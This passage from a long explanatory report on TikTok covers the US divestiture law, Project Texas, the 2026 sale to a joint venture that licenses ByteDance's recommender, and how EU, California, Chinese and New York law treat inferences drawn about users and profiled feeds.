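The word "data" in the ruling therefore covers inference as well as collection. The justices did not have to choose between them, because a sale would cut off ByteDance's access to both new records and new inferences. It would do less about those the company already had. When Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell, in August 2020, he also told it to give up any data "obtained or derived from" American users, and derived data would include inferences. The 2024 law forbids a continuing agreement to share data but does not require ByteDance to give up what it already has, though a president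 could insist on deletion before approving a sale.

Before a ban took effect, the law required TikTok to give users who asked a copy of any data it held about their accounts, or face a penalty of up to $500 for each user affected. That data might have included a profile inferred about the user, but the law's examples are posts, photos, videos and account information, so a user would have had to argue that a profile was covered.

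### Project Texas

TikTok's alternative to a sale was Project Texas, a $1.5 billion plan to prevent ByteDance from accessing Americans' data. TikTok began the project while negotiating with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers. It sent the committee its final proposal for a security agreement in August 2022 and carried out parts of the plan without waiting for an answer.

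A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would hold Americans' data on servers run by Oracle, and the government would approve its senior managers. Oracle would inspect the app's code. If TikTok broke certain rules, the government could order the app to shut down for a time.

The agreement sorted data into three kinds. The new mother's viewing records would be protected data, which ByteDance's staff could see only under special procedures. Any video she posted publicly would be public data and could go to China, as could "excepted" data, which included certain technical fields and anything users had agreed to share. TikTok would train the recommender system that inferred she had a baby on Oracle's servers in the US, and American staff would run it. ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, would still write its code.

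On 6 March 2023, officials told TikTok that the proposal was not enough. They wanted a sale to a trusted buyer and the development of the algorithm moved out of China. The government later gave the D.C. Circuit several reasons:

- Some data on Americans would still go to China, and ByteDance's executives would still direct the US business.
- Officials did not believe that they could detect violations. After long technical talks with Oracle, they doubted that its review of the code would be adequate.
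- Even if Oracle checked every line, China could still influence the app through its ordinary commercial features, which a code review would not catch.
- The shutdown power applied only in limited circumstances, and officials could not use it on their own judgment of the danger.

TikTok's expert Christopher Simkins disagreed in a sworn reply to the U.S. government (2024). He assumed that the threat from China was high and asked only whether the agreement would contain it. He concluded that it would, because once Oracle was running the recommender system, ByteDance could neither feed data into it nor alter it. He thought China would probably find it easier to influence other social networks in the US than a version of TikTok under such close inspection.

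TikTok had asked Simkins for his opinion, which covered the agreement "if implemented as written". The government's main objection was that ByteDance would not implement it as written, so the two sides were partly answering different questions. The judges decided that it was for the government to assess whether ByteDance would comply.

Former employees gave the government some reason for its distrust. In *TikTok's effort to wall off U.S. user data*, Sternlicht (2024) reports that the data security team had its own American version of Lark, the company's messaging system, but mostly used a version ByteDance ran in China because colleagues outside the team couldn't use the American one. TikTok called the report inaccurate. One of the two sources left in June 2022 and the other in early 2023, about when TikTok says it finished the secure system, so their accounts don't show how well it worked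 afterwards.

Enforcing a ban on sending data abroad could also have harmed privacy because, as Gorsuch noted, the US government might itself have to monitor the flow of Americans' data. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry that the shutdown power would involve officials in the daily running of a platform for speech.

### What the public evidence showed

The best evidence concerned ByteDance's own staff. Some had looked up journalists' IP addresses. Employees had also sent significant amounts of restricted data about American users through Lark, which stored it on servers in China, according to a statement for the U.S. government by David Newman, a senior Justice Department lawyer. Newman based his statement on interviews with people who knew TikTok's operations. He also said that, as of 2022, Lark had search tools for gathering user data in bulk, one of which let staff in the US and China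 collect information on people according to their views on gun control, abortion or religion.

That tool came close to profiling users by political belief. It worked from users' "content or expressions", so it may have found only people who had stated their views, without inferring anything. Newman did not say that anyone had used it for political purposes, and his account was second-hand.

Another tool could suppress posts that contained certain words. Some of its settings applied only to users in China, and in 2022 TikTok was investigating whether anyone had used the other settings in the US. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department says TikTok collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion* (2024) reports that the department also pointed to "heating", in which staff promote a chosen video until it reaches a set number of views. TikTok said that it used heating for business purposes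 and that American reviewers checked videos promoted in the US. Heating let staff override the recommender system, but this doesn't show that China had told them to.

There was no public proof that the Chinese state had obtained Americans' data from TikTok. Sternlicht wrote in April 2024 that there was no evidence of it. A House committee did cite press reports that Chinese agents had inspected TikTok's internal platform. The D.C. Circuit mentioned those reports but said its decision did not depend on them.

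The government admitted to the D.C. Circuit that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. But it said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The judges' opinion doesn't describe what the companies censored or where. The judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content for China.

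The government also submitted classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers could not see. Both courts said they had not relied on it, so the evidence on which they upheld the law is public, and it is mostly about what China could do. The judges thought that was enough, because Congress may act on a reasonable prediction in matters of national security. Secret interference would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence that it never happened.

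### Could China buy the data instead?

The most common objection to the law was that China didn't need TikTok to get Americans' data. In *TikTok is Not the Only Problem*, written for the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center in March 2023, Schroeder and Fitzgerald argued that China could buy the data from brokers. They pointed out that Oracle, the company meant to protect TikTok's data, was one of the largest brokers and claimed to sell data on more than 300 million people. When the group asked Oracle in 2020 to promise not to sell TikTok's data, Oracle refused.

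TikTok made a similar argument in court, saying that China was unlikely to demand data from ByteDance because China had better ways to get it. The government's evidence partly supports this. The government believes that China has stolen personnel records from a federal agency, financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting company, and health data on nearly 80 million from an insurer. But those thefts also show that China wants such data and collects it from several places, and each new source makes the others more useful. For example, a viewing log might suggest what worries an official whose name appears in a stolen personnel file.

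Controlling an app would also let China request a chosen person's records and keep watching her from then on, which it couldn't do by buying a file of past records from a broker. The U.S. government raised this possibility of "targeted collection" alongside its worry about bulk data.

Congress also answered the objection directly. The package that contained the divestiture law included another law that bars data brokers from selling or giving Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. The U.S. Code's list of sensitive data includes health, precise location, religion, private messages and "the video content requested or selected by an individual", so the new mother's viewing history would count.

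The broker law deals with inference more clearly than the divestiture law does, because it also covers any other data that a broker provides to an adversary for the purpose of identifying something on its list. Shopping records are not on the list, but a broker would break the law by selling them to a Chinese company so that the company could work out who was pregnant. But a regulator would have to prove that purpose. If the buyer said it wanted the records to plan deliveries and inferred the pregnancies later, the clause might not apply.

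The law also does not cover an app that sells its own users' records, because it defines a "broker" as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. The Justice Department's bulk data rule, which took effect in April 2025, covers some of those sales. It bars Americans from selling large amounts of sensitive data to buyers linked to China and five other countries, even if the seller collected the data itself and removed the names. "Large" means more than 1,000 devices in a year for precise location and more than 10,000 people for health records. But the rule's categories of sensitive data do not include viewing histories.

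These measures make the objection weaker than it was in March 2023, when neither existed. It still has some force, because a buyer can hide behind a company in a third country and no rule about sales would have prevented the thefts. Schroeder and Fitzgerald wanted Congress to limit what every company collects. Congress did not, and both 2024 laws left American companies free to collect the same records and draw the same conclusions.

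## What did the sale of TikTok's US business change?

ByteDance closed the sale on 22 January 2026, a year after the Supreme Court upheld the divestiture law. A new company now stores Americans' viewing records and trains the software that picks their videos. ByteDance still owns that software, which can still infer from the new mother's viewing that she has a baby.

### Who owns and runs the new company

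The founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, describes who owns the joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the company as Chinese-controlled. Three "managing investors" hold 15% each: Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake, and MGX, which is based in the United Arab Emirates. The smaller investors include the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell.

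Fortune (2025) reported that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold another 30.1%. Together, ByteDance and these affiliates would therefore own half of the joint venture. ByteDance investors from outside the adversary countries don't count towards the 20% threshold, but they have a reason to want ByteDance to prosper.

Four of the joint venture's seven directors represent outside investors or are independent of TikTok's old owners, but Shou Chew, who still runs TikTok worldwide, also has a seat. The joint venture grew out of the subsidiary that TikTok set up for Project Texas, and its chief executive and chief security officer both came from that subsidiary.

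ByteDance kept the parts of TikTok's US business that earn the money. Companies in TikTok's global business still run advertising, marketing and online shopping in the US, and they make sure American and foreign users can see each other's videos. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations* describes a memo telling some American staff that they would work for a separate company under ByteDance instead of joining the joint venture.

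| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' viewing records | Mostly on Oracle's US servers, according to TikTok | Oracle's US servers, under the joint venture |
| Recommender system's code | ByteDance wrote it | ByteDance licenses it to the joint venture |
| Training | ByteDance, partly in China, according to the government | The joint venture, on US users' data |
| Rules on what people may post | TikTok | The joint venture |
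| Advertising and shopping | TikTok | Companies that ByteDance controls |
| Inferences about each user | The recommender system draws them | The recommender system draws them |

### What retraining changes

The joint venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" the recommender system on US users' data. According to Quartz (2026), it licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, then retrains and reviews it.

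Retraining adjusts the numbers in the system's weights and embeddings to fit new viewing records. If the system's estimates of people's tastes were distorted, perhaps because censors had removed some videos from the records used to train it, retraining on American records could correct those estimates.

Retraining doesn't change anything that people set by hand, such as how much a second of playtime counts in the scoring formula, or any rule that a programmer has written into the code. In an invented example, a clip about Taiwan scores 4 for a viewer and a cooking clip scores 3, but a hidden rule halves the score of anything about Taiwan. The Taiwan clip falls to 2, so she sees the cooking clip. After retraining, the software might estimate that she is a little more interested in Taiwan and score the clip 4.4, but the rule would cut that to 2.2 and she would still see the cooking clip.

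Much also depends on whether the engineers retrain the recommendation algorithm from scratch or start from ByteDance's parameters. Retraining from scratch would erase everything the algorithm learned under ByteDance. If they keep the parameters, an old distortion will fade only as far as the new data contradicts it. The joint venture has not said which it is doing.

Neither method would stop the feed from profiling anyone. Software trained only on Americans would still infer that the new mother has a baby, because American parents watch both sleep clips and pram reviews. If the engineers deleted her embedding, she would soon rebuild it by watching, as Kaplan and colleagues' test accounts did.

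Some users thought their profiles had disappeared when the sale went through. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that one person's feed looked like a new account's. Others were shown videos they had liked weeks or months before, with the likes still attached, so TikTok had kept the records in at least those cases. These stories are poor evidence that anyone had retrained the recommendation algorithm, because a similar bug had appeared in December, before the sale, and a data centre failed in the week of the sale.

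### What ByteDance can still learn

In March 2026 the joint venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, wrote to the White House that ByteDance's outside systems and staff "are prohibited from directly accessing or retrieving data from the secured U.S. environment". The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department memorandum, quotes her letter. Outside auditors are to check the joint venture's security programme.

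A rule like this can keep viewing records inside the joint venture while still letting it share what it infers from them. ByteDance's companies still sell the advertisements, which have to be matched to users. The joint venture could do the matching itself and tell the advertising business only how many people saw each advertisement. Or it could pass on a signal that a particular account is interested in baby products, which would give ByteDance the inference that makes a viewing log valuable without the log itself. The companies have not published enough to show which arrangement they use.

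TikTok's new privacy policy is looser than the old one on remote access to user data. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) scored the 2024 and 2026 policies with the same method and found that the new one did worse on transparency and on protecting users, mainly because it no longer limits remote access by companies in TikTok's corporate group to "as needed". Users lost a written promise, but this doesn't prove that more people now look at their data.

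The founding announcement also doesn't mention deleting the records and inferences ByteDance already had. A licence normally leaves the owner with its own copy, so ByteDance presumably still has software trained on data from some 170 million Americans. This is close to the danger the Lawfare article described, and no rule about storing future records would remove it.

### Does the licence break the law?

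Under the divestiture law, a sale counts only if it ends any operational relationship with the old owner, including any cooperation over the algorithm. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that is hawkish on China, thinks the deal probably fails this test. In *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026), he argues that ByteDance keeps control of the source code and could use it to manipulate what Americans see. He adds that retraining on American data was not new, since the company had done it before.

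Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, reached a similar view, although he had opposed the law because he thought complying with it would force TikTok offline. In a letter to the joint venture's chief executive, Markey (2026) called the licence exactly the kind of continuing relationship that Congress had meant to prohibit, and wrote that the deal violated "the spirit, if not the letter, of the law".

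Whether the arrangement violates the letter of the law may depend on the terms of the licence, which are secret. If ByteDance handed over one copy of the code and did nothing more, the joint venture could argue that the two companies no longer cooperate. If ByteDance's engineers send regular updates, that argument is hard to make. Markey asked which it was. But Congress left the judgment to the president, and Trump had already found in an order of September 2025 that the planned sale would qualify.

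Markey also doubted the safeguards. He cited an estimate that TikTok's algorithms run to two billion lines of code, which Oracle had expected to take three years to review. That works out at about 1.8 million lines a day. The estimate comes from the 2024 court case, and AI tools have since made reading code much quicker. Markey also argued, as the government had in court, that a code review can't catch the misuse of ordinary commercial features, and AI tools don't solve that problem. He added that ByteDance could hide a change to the feed inside an urgent security fix, so that the joint venture would have to choose between leaving its users exposed and skipping the review.

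Reuters' *Democratic senator wants TikTok US JV, Oracle to answer questions* (2026) reported that the senator also wrote to Oracle. He asked the joint venture to list, by 18 June, every kind of data that would flow back to ByteDance. Neither company appears to have published an answer.

The deal described in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) looks a lot like Project Texas, the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The change of owners answers one of the government's objections to that plan, that ByteDance's executives would still direct the US business. Oracle's review of the code is much the same, though officials had not trusted it to catch manipulation. The published terms are weaker in one respect, since the founding announcement doesn't mention the government's powers under Project Texas to approve senior managers and shut the app down.

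In October 2026 Politico reported that the joint venture's staff still relied on ByteDance's systems. How much this matters depends on which systems they use. Data could leak through a messaging service shared with ByteDance, as happened with Lark before the sale. The separation would be mostly nominal if staff needed ByteDance's tools to run the feed.

### TikTok on government phones

A separate law had banned TikTok from federal devices since December 2022. It covers "TikTok or any successor application or service" that ByteDance, or a company it owns, develops or provides. The White House asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether the ban still applied. The office answered in February and March 2026 and wrote up its answer on 16 July. On 10 August the White House budget director withdrew the instructions that had enforced the ban (Vought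 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser, who signed the memorandum, read "TikTok" in the 2022 law as the version that ByteDance provided, which would allow an unrelated app with the same name. He concluded that ByteDance no longer provides or develops the American version, because the joint venture runs it and is retraining the algorithm. He also read "owned" as meaning a controlling stake, and ByteDance's 19.9% stake is not controlling.

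The third step is the most persuasive. Few people would say that someone who holds some of Meta's shares owns Meta, and the divestiture law allows a foreign stake below 20%. Gaiser admitted that comparing the two laws could support the opposite conclusion, since Congress wrote an exception for a sale into the 2024 law but not the 2022 one. Mike Masnick, who had long called the case against TikTok a moral panic, objected in Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) that Congress had banned the app by name, and that users were still on the same app as before the sale.

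The second step is weaker. Retraining adjusts the numbers inside software that ByteDance wrote, and a company that retrains borrowed software has not developed it. Gaiser never mentions the licence. He also took his account of the joint venture's safeguards from Tirol's letter, though he conceded that different facts could call his reading of "owned" into question. The government had refused to rely on promises from ByteDance that it couldn't check, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that officials had checked the joint venture's promises.

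The memorandum therefore settles only a narrow question, since it concerns federal phones and takes as given the president's finding that the sale qualified. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in letting federal staff install the app, as quoted in EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026).

### Has the feed changed?

No published study has compared how closely the feed fits individual users before and after the sale. The nearest thing is Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, in which eight academics examined whether the new owners were suppressing political videos. They counted public posts and views from 1 to 29 January 2026 for political keywords such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and for nonpolitical ones such as "recipe" and "oscar". WBHM's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship,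 but they remain wary* reports that the analysis covered more than 100,000 videos.

Posts on every subject fell almost to zero on 25 January, when the data centre failed. Posts about immigration enforcement and the Minneapolis shootings were back a day later, and views began to recover too. The failure is a better explanation than censorship, which would not account for the drop in posts about unrelated subjects such as recipes. But the count for "trump" could have stayed level even if the feed had shown fewer videos critical of Trump and more that praised him. One of the eight, Benjamin Guinaudeau, told Allyn (2026) that outsiders might notice if TikTok dropped all political content but could hardly detect subtle changes, because the company releases too little data.

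Three months after the sale, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour from 3 to 28 April. They compared views per follower on either side of three disputes and found no significant difference. In the dispute over Trump, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have more views per follower than a randomly chosen account from the other side about 54% of the time, but with only 31 accounts in that comparison, the true figure could be as high as about 75%. On immigration enforcement they had 11 accounts, too few to conclude anything.

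Their paper also gives reason for caution about claims of censorship. When they treated each hourly reading as independent evidence, the gap between the two sides looked overwhelming. But when they assigned accounts to sides at random, so that there was no real difference to find, the same method still reported one 95% of the time.

They have no figures from before the sale. An earlier audit in which Ibrahim took part used automated accounts and reported that the feed favoured Republican content during the 2024 campaign. Repeating that audit now would give a proper comparison, but it would test only political bias. A platform can show balanced content about Trump and still infer which users are pregnant, gay or in debt.

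### What users gained

The sale gave people who worried about Beijing some reassurance, because ByteDance lost its majority and a company with a mostly American board now controls the records and decides what people may post. How much this helps them depends on a secret licence and on safeguards that the joint venture describes but outsiders can't inspect.

For people who care more generally about who receives their information, the sale replaced some recipients with others. Oracle is a government contractor that was also a large data broker until 2024. An executive of MGX, the Emirati investor, sits on the joint venture's security committee. The sale may make a federal employee with secrets to protect safer, but it may not help an immigrant who fears the American authorities more than the Chinese ones. Such fears could explain some of the alarm over the privacy policy in January.

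People who object to being profiled gained nothing from the sale. The recommender system still makes the same kinds of inferences from the same kinds of records, and the new policy allows the company to collect more. The founding announcement contains no promise to show users their profiles or let them switch the inferences off. The sale most clearly benefited people who wanted TikTok to stay as it was, since they could keep using the same app, with a feed that is much like the old one by every available measurement.

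## Do privacy laws cover inferences?

The sale of TikTok's US business did not limit what the app can infer about its users, so any limit has to come from other laws. Privacy laws mostly deal with collecting and sharing data, but the EU's and California's cover inferences to some extent. China, the EU, New York and California have also regulated personalised feeds directly.

### Inputs and outputs in European law

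The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and gives people rights over their personal data, including rights to get a copy of that data, correct it and delete it. The Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that these rights are much weaker for what a company concludes about someone than for the data it started with. They call inferences "economy class" personal data.

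They trace the weakness to two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The first, in 2014, concerned people who had applied to live in the Netherlands and wanted to see the legal reasoning about their cases. The Court held that an applicant's name and similar facts were personal data but the reasoning was not. In 2017 it ruled that an examiner's comments on Peter Nowak's failed accountancy exam were his personal data, but that he had no right to correct them. He could use data protection law to check that his script was complete, but to dispute the mark he would have to use the exam's own complaints procedure.

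A viewer who disputes an inference usually has no such procedure. If TikTok wrongly inferred that the new mother was depressed, she could correct her date of birth but perhaps not the inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that companies are mostly free to assess people as they like, unless another law, such as one against discrimination, limits them. Both rulings applied the law that the GDPR replaced, so judges could still interpret the GDPR more broadly. European regulators already do, and hold that people may see, correct and delete a profile as well as the data behind it.

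The GDPR also makes it hard for people to find out that a company has inferred something about them. A company must notify people when it collects data from them, and usually when it gets data about them from someone else, but neither duty applies when it draws a conclusion itself. The law doesn't cover software that never identifies anyone. Wachter and Mittelstadt describe a shopping trolley that could suggest products such as nappies, based on its contents and how fast the customer is pushing it, without identifying the customer.

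They propose a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and to those that are hard to verify but used for important decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

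In the invented example from earlier, a viewer who finished five baby videos had either an 83% or a 28% chance of being a new parent, depending on how many other people liked such videos. A lender that wanted to use the inference would have to show which figure was right and why taste in videos should affect a loan at all. Using it to choose videos for her feed would need less justification, since a mistake would only mean a few dull videos. But an inference that she had postnatal depression might invade her privacy enough to fall under the right, even if it were used only for the feed.

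Wachter and Mittelstadt largely support the claim that the harm comes from inference. They think data collection is less of a problem than what companies can infer from the data, but they still say that nobody should collect sensitive data without explicit consent. The EU has not adopted the right to reasonable inferences that they proposed.

### When ordinary data reveals a sensitive trait

In August 2022 the Court of Justice (CJEU) strengthened the protection against one kind of inference in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. A Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The case arose when one of these people objected.

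A declaration could name the person's spouse or partner. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judges held that publishing the name was "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person". If a man's declaration names a husband, readers can infer that he is probably gay or bisexual. Another firm, Mason Hayes & Curran, reports that the judges decided data is sensitive if a sensitive fact can be inferred from it by "comparison or deduction". The Court's adviser had taken a narrower view.

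The GDPR forbids companies from processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. On a broad reading of the ruling, TikTok's records of who watched videos on gay topics would be sensitive in Europe, even though the company labelled only the videos. However, a spouse's name reveals someone's sexual orientation with near certainty, while a viewing record only makes a particular orientation more likely. If a small increase in likelihood is enough, almost all data is sensitive, which was Solove's objection to such categories. If near certainty is required, the ruling won't cover much of what a feed infers.

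According to Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act*, the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories. TikTok would therefore break the law if it showed the new mother an advertisement for antidepressants because it had inferred she was depressed. It could probably still legally target her with advertisements for prams, because the sensitive categories include health but not having children.

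### California counts inferences as personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws from other personal information to profile a consumer's preferences, behaviour, attitudes and other characteristics. The act also gives Californians a right to know what information a business has collected about them.

Kevin Kiley, then a state legislator, asked whether that right extended to inferences a business had made itself. His letter suggested that a business doesn't "collect" a conclusion it has reached on its own. In the California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), Rob Bonta answered that the right does extend to these inferences, because it covers information collected *about* a consumer, not only information collected *from* her.

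A business must disclose an inference that it drew from the kinds of information listed in the law, such as online activity, and used to build a profile. So a shop that works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel, then deletes the code, has nothing to disclose. But a business that uses people's information to predict their tendencies must disclose the predictions, even if it relied only on public records.

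Businesses do not have to reveal trade secrets. Bonta thought a company's algorithm might be a trade secret, but the law requires the company to hand over only the "individualized products of its secret algorithm". A company that wants to withhold an inference has to prove that the inference itself is a trade secret. The opinion is advisory, so a court could disagree with it.

Bonta wrote that inferences "appear to be at the heart of the problems" that the law addresses. However, the same distinction between "about" and "from" may weaken the right to delete, which the opinion describes as covering the information that a business collects from consumers. A Californian could therefore have a right to see an inference but not to have it deleted.

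### A viewer asks TikTok what it has inferred

Suppose the new mother lives in California and asks TikTok for everything it has inferred about her. TikTok has 45 days to reply, or up to 90 if it needs longer. If its files contain a label such as "new parent", it must tell her, because it inferred the label from her online activity and uses it to predict what she will watch.

TikTok may have no such label, only the numbers in her embedding. Under Bonta's test, the embedding probably counts as an inference too, because the software computed it from her viewing and uses it to predict her behaviour. TikTok could argue that the embedding is a trade secret, but would have to explain why.

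If she won, she might learn almost nothing. In the earlier example, her list was (0.8, 0.2). If the engineers swapped the two positions in every list, hers would be (0.2, 0.8) and every prediction would stay the same. Her numbers mean something only when combined with the videos' lists, which TikTok would not have to send her because they are not about her.

California's regulations require a business to answer a consumer's request for her personal information in a meaningful and understandable way, according to Bonta. TikTok could do this by listing the kinds of videos it expects her to watch more than most people do, with baby care near the top. Someone would still have to decide whether to describe that as "interested in baby care" or "has a baby". TikTok might never have inferred that she has a baby, and Bonta's opinion does not require a company to make new inferences in order to disclose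 them.

In the EU she would use the GDPR's right to a copy of her data. Regulators say this includes her profile, but the Court's older rulings leave some doubt, and TikTok could again object that a copy would reveal trade secrets. Her other rights also differ between the two places:

| What she wants | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| To see an inference | Yes, unless TikTok proves it is a trade secret | Yes, according to regulators, subject to trade secrets |
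| To correct a wrong one | She can ask for corrections, but it is unclear whether this covers predictions | Yes, according to regulators, but the Court's rulings suggest not |
| To delete it | Probably not, if the right covers only data collected from her | Yes, according to regulators |
| To get a feed without profiling | No such right for adults | Yes |

The mother would find it hard to tell whether TikTok had sent everything. Mosnar and colleagues could spot the likes missing from TikTok's records because they had programmed the accounts, but she has no independent record of what TikTok inferred about her. In California she also can't sue over an incomplete answer, because consumers there may sue only over some data breaches and only the state can enforce the rest of the law.

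### Feeds without profiling

The Digital Services Act lets Europeans avoid a profiled feed without having to understand their profile. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender system (Prighter, *Article 38 Recommender systems*). Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, explains that a user's online behaviour must not determine what she sees in such a feed, or in what order. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world.

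A platform can keep profiling users in the background after they switch feeds. The EU's data protection authorities, acting together as the EDPB (2025), say platforms should stop collecting and processing data to profile users while those users have the non-profiled feed on. They also say platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. If platforms followed this advice, switching feeds would limit data collection as well as inference.

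Campaigners say platforms make the option hard to use. In March 2026 EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, complained to the Belgian regulator that YouTube uses deceptive design to steer people towards its profiled feed. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte filed a complaint about Meta. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* similarly found that platforms had done more to explain their recommender systems than to let users control them.

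China's regulations on algorithmic recommendation go further in one respect. Since March 2022 they have required services to let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and delete the labels used to make those recommendations. Deleting a label lets a user reject an inference directly, but only if the service keeps readable labels, and software can infer the same thing again from the next few videos the user watches.

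### How many people switch?

No platform appears to have published how many of its European users have chosen the feed without profiling. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' interviews, in which all three people who had turned personalisation off turned it back on.

A low number, say 2%, would not mean that the other 98% don't mind being profiled. Some would not know about the option, others would have given up looking for it, and many people leave any default alone, as Lin found with ticked boxes. Anyone who suspected that TikTok would keep profiling them anyway would have little reason to accept a worse feed.

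Apple's tracking prompt was a fairer test because it put the two choices side by side and refusing didn't make the app worse. Most users refused tracking. A platform could run a similar test by offering every user a choice between a profiled and an unprofiled feed on the opening screen. Even then, people might choose the profiled feed for its better videos despite the profiling, so the test would measure how much they would give up to avoid being profiled.

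### Children's feeds in New York and California

New York and California have reversed the default for children. New York passed its law in 2024 and published the rules in July 2026. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that from January 2027, platforms will have to restrict children's access to feeds based on their past likes and engagement, and adults will have to prove their age to keep using them.

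California's law of the same year, SB 976, bars platforms from showing minors feeds built from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged it under the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of the law in place in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the judges would not rule on the feed rules as a whole because NetChoice had not shown how those rules would apply across the internet.

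Meta, TikTok and YouTube then asked a court to block the law, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that a platform engages in speech when it chooses which posts to allow. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgment, but called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that she will watch them, not because its managers judge the videos to be good.

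Meta tried again to block the law, saying that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a judge again refused to pause it.

If Davila is right that inferring what people want isn't speech, American legislators have much more freedom to regulate it, perhaps for adults as well as children. But TikTok's feed doesn't simply mirror what users want, because the company chooses how much a like or a second of viewing counts towards a video's score. Still, choosing those values to keep people watching is not obviously the same as expressing a view.

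A newer California law, AB 1709, forbids platforms to offer children under 16 "addictive" features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, according to *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines could reach $50,000 for each affected child.

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits against California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits on 4 November. Meta argues that arranging posts is like a newspaper's choice of stories, and that a 1996 federal law, known as Section 230, also stops states from punishing a platform for how it displays other people's posts (Rijo, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*, 2026). TikTok argues that it would have to redesign what it offers younger users. Its joint venture, which was formed because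 of Congress's law, is one of the plaintiffs, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).

### What the rules could cost

A platform has to find out which users are children before it can treat them differently. NetChoice complained that SB 976 would lead to "mass collection of sensitive data from adults and minors". Some age checks rely on inference. The age-verification company Verifymy can estimate whether someone is an adult from an email address alone, by looking up where they have used it, such as with a mortgage provider. A law meant to stop companies from drawing inferences about children may therefore lead them to draw more inferences about all their users.

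The rules could also prevent useful inferences. Google says that AB 1709 would make it harder to give under-16s safe and enriching experiences on YouTube. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but software that detects a teenager watching videos about self-harm could show her fewer of them, which a feed that doesn't use data on her behaviour can't do. Children would also lose recommendations they like.

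Rights to correct inferences have a different drawback. Wachter and Mittelstadt note that a loan applicant is asking the bank to assess her, which would be pointless if she could rewrite the assessment. Their proposal would let her challenge only unreasonable inferences. Someone would still have to decide what counts as reasonable for each use, and a regulator that set the standard too high would prevent good predictions along with bad ones.

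Rules that only require disclosure, like California's right to know, cost less because companies can keep making predictions, but these rules also protect consumers less. The mother could learn that TikTok has inferred she has a baby, but TikTok could still act on that inference.

### Is a federal law likely?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and one is unlikely to pass soon. The most successful attempt, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, would have covered data that companies derive about people, including inferences. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Its successor in 2024, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled before a committee vote. The main disputes were over whether a federal law should override state laws such as California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue companies. Any privacy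 bill that the present Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.
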